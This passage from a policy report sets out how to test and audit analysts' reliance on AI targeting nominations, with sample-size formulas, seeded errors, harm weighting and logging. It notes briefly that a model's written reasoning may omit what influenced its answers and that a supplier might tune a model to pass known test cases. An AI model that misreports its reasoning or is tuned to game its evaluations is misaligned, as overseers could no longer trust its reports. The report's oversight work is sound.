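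The main score for a control should be total harm over the series of cases. A successful adjustment removes the easy, repetitive mistakes from the list, and the remaining ones may be harder to catch. The analysts might then follow a larger share of the wrong advice they see, even though they approve fewer wrong strikes overall.

The ministry can test the new display and the control together by dividing analysts into four groups: neither, display only, control only, and both. Each analyst's results then count toward both the test of the display and the test of the control. Testing whether the control works better with the new display than with the old one would require about four times as many analysts to detect an effect of the same size.

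### How many trials it takes

Suppose analysts with the old display follow 30% of wrong advice, and the ministry wants to be able to detect a fall to 20%. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of wrong-advice trials in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. It allows for differences in either direction, which is prudent because Raees and Papangelis counted five studies in which an intervention made reliance worse and seven in which it helped. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real.

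If the system is wrong 5% of the time, each group would have to judge about 5,800 ordinary nominations to see 290 wrong ones, or 29,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Seeding avoids this because the testers choose how many wrong nominations each analyst sees.

The figure of 290 assumes that every trial is independent, as if each came from a different person. A careless analyst tends to be careless repeatedly, so ten trials from her are worth less than one trial from each of ten people. The number of trials has to be multiplied by

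1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where *m* is the number of wrong-advice trials per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 to 1. The table assumes a value of 0.1, which a pilot test could check.

| Wrong-advice trials per analyst | Trials per group | Analysts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 406 | 82 |
| 10 | 551 | 56 |
| 20 | 841 | 43 |

Adding more trials per analyst brings diminishing returns. Even with unlimited trials, the test would need at least 29 analysts in each group. Ten trials per analyst is a reasonable compromise, but it won't support firm conclusions about particular kinds of error. If each analyst sees two examples of each of five kinds, the margin of error on the difference between displays would be about 12 percentage points for each kind.

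Underreliance can be harder to measure. With a system that is right 95% of the time, a rise in *u* of only half a percentage point cancels the benefit of a 10-point fall in *f* if both errors count equally. Detecting that rise from a starting rate of 6% would take about 33,000 independent right-advice trials per group. If approving a wrong nomination is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the rise that cancels the benefit is 5.3 points, and about 440 trials per group are enough to detect it. A group of 56 analysts who each judge 90 right nominations provides 5,040 trials, equivalent to about 510 independent ones. A test of this size could therefore show whether the new display reduces harm under the ten-to-one weighting, but not whether it reduces the number of errors.

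### Why seeded errors may flatter the operator

In this test, 10 of each analyst's 100 nominations are wrong, which is twice the rate in service. Analysts who keep finding mistakes will look for more of them. They also know they are being tested and that nobody will die if they take too long. They may therefore follow wrong advice less often than they would after three quiet months on the job.

One remedy is to vary how often errors appear. Testers can show some analysts two wrong nominations in 100 and others ten, to test whether people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But with only two per analyst, a full comparison of the displays would need 160 analysts per group instead of 56. An option that needs fewer analysts is to begin with a long run of correct nominations and score the first seeded error separately, because analysts are least prepared for that one.

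The agency can also plant errors in normal work, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A welfare office could add an invented claimant to the queue. In targeting, the software would have to withdraw a false nomination the moment an analyst approved it, and a failure could kill someone. Armed forces should use false nominations only in exercises until they have a very reliable way to withdraw them.

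### Reading the results

The test contains more wrong nominations than the analysts would see in service, so its raw error count is misleading. The testers should measure *f* and *u* separately, then combine them using the system's accuracy in service. The table shows invented results per 1,000 nominations for a system that is correct 95% of the time. Approving a wrong nomination counts as ten units of harm, and rejecting a correct nomination counts as one unit.

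| | Wrong nominations approved | Right nominations rejected | Errors | Harm | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 100% | 0% | 50 | 500 | 0 |
| Analyst alone | 36% | 12% | 132 | 294 | 10 |
| Analyst with old display | 30% | 6% | 72 | 207 | 4 |
| Analyst with new display | 20% | 8% | 86 | 176 | 5 |

The system alone makes the fewest errors but does the most harm. The new display leads to 14 more errors per 1,000 nominations than the old one, but it reduces harm if approving a wrong nomination is more than 3.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one. It also takes an extra minute per case. If the headquarters can't spare that minute, the testers should repeat the comparison at four minutes per case, because the reduction in harm may disappear.

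### What has to continue after approval

A test covers one version of a system, used by particular people in particular conditions, and all of these change. CSET recommends that armed forces certify units continuously, require those involved in lethal operations to pass qualifying examinations, and appoint an officer in each unit to document flaws and mistakes. The seeded cases could serve as the qualifying examination.

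The ministry also needs logs that link each piece of advice to the decision that followed. A useful entry would record the model version, the settings, the sources and their dates, what the analyst opened, how long she took, what she decided and what the target turned out to be. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, reviewers of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. The commentary warns that nobody can learn from a failure in this way if an AI system chose the target through a process nobody can trace.

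Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve the model's written reasoning for this purpose. That would help, but the reasoning may omit what influenced the answer, as the faithfulness tests showed. Investigators should also be able to rerun the case with one document removed. To do that, they need the ministry to keep the inputs and the exact version of the model, even after the developer has replaced it.

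Auditing also came up in Congress on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Joe Chapa, of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, addressed how to audit such decisions afterwards. A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance, possibly leading to faulty operations.

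An audit should include a random sample of approved nominations as well as the ones that ended badly, because reviewers can't estimate the error rate from complaints and disasters alone. If independent reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen approvals and find none wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The audit should also sample rejected nominations to detect underreliance.

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they give reviewers more cases to study. The cancelled boarding of the Chinese cargo ship would be an obvious one. Reviewers should ask who caught the mistake, how many people had already passed it on, and whether the person who caught it was following a procedure or was just lucky. Staff will report fewer near misses if each report counts against them, so a sudden fall in reports may mean that staff are withholding them.

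Updates are a practical problem if new models arrive every few months. The Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, a Senate bill described in MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, would require new reviews after significant changes to AI capabilities. Changing a threshold or standing instructions can matter as much as changing the model, so the ministry should treat those changes as grounds for review too.

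The ministry doesn't have to repeat the full test for every new model. It can run all the old cases through the model without analysts and compare its answers and explanations with the previous version's. If they differ much, it can bring back a small group of analysts to look for a large deterioration. Detecting a rise in overreliance from 20% to 40% takes about 80 independent wrong-advice trials per version, or roughly 15 analysts with ten trials each. The ministry should keep some of the cases secret from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the model to pass.

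### Secrecy, cost and speed

Armed forces have good reason to keep detailed test results secret. If a published table showed that analysts miss planted documents more often than outdated records, an enemy would learn what to plant. Testers with security clearance can still work inside the military, give the full figures to the relevant committees of Congress or parliament, and publish the method and whether the system passed. The public would have to trust these testers, so they shouldn't report to the people who bought the system.

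The effort required is a weaker objection. With 56 analysts in each of three groups and the times in the table, the test takes about 1,800 analyst hours, roughly one person's working year. Building the cases and taking 168 analysts away from their duties for a day or two would probably be harder. A small agency may not have that many caseworkers, but several agencies using the same software could share a test. They could also have each caseworker use both displays in random order, which requires fewer people because each person is compared with herself. The drawback is that someone who learns from the new display to check dates may keep doing so with the old one.

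The argument from speed deserves more attention, because if an enemy can find and strike targets faster, a slow and careful procedure may get one's own soldiers killed. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds per decision, and existing reviews can't keep up. But 86 seconds is the average time between strikes. Each reviewer can have longer, since several teams can work in parallel and start before the first day.

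The test can take place long before a war, so it needn't slow any strike. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls shouldn't constrain AI so much that the military misses opportunities. The test would also measure those missed opportunities, by recording the minutes spent per case and the share of right nominations rejected. If the results show that a safeguard wastes time without catching mistakes, commanders will have grounds to drop it.

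The War on the Rocks commentary proposes to speed up oversight by having a second AI system challenge each target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The second system could find the outdated record that five tired reviewers missed, but it could also raise so many false alarms that analysts start to ignore it, or make them feel that someone else has already checked. The ministry could test for these effects by adding a group that sees the second system's warnings on screen.
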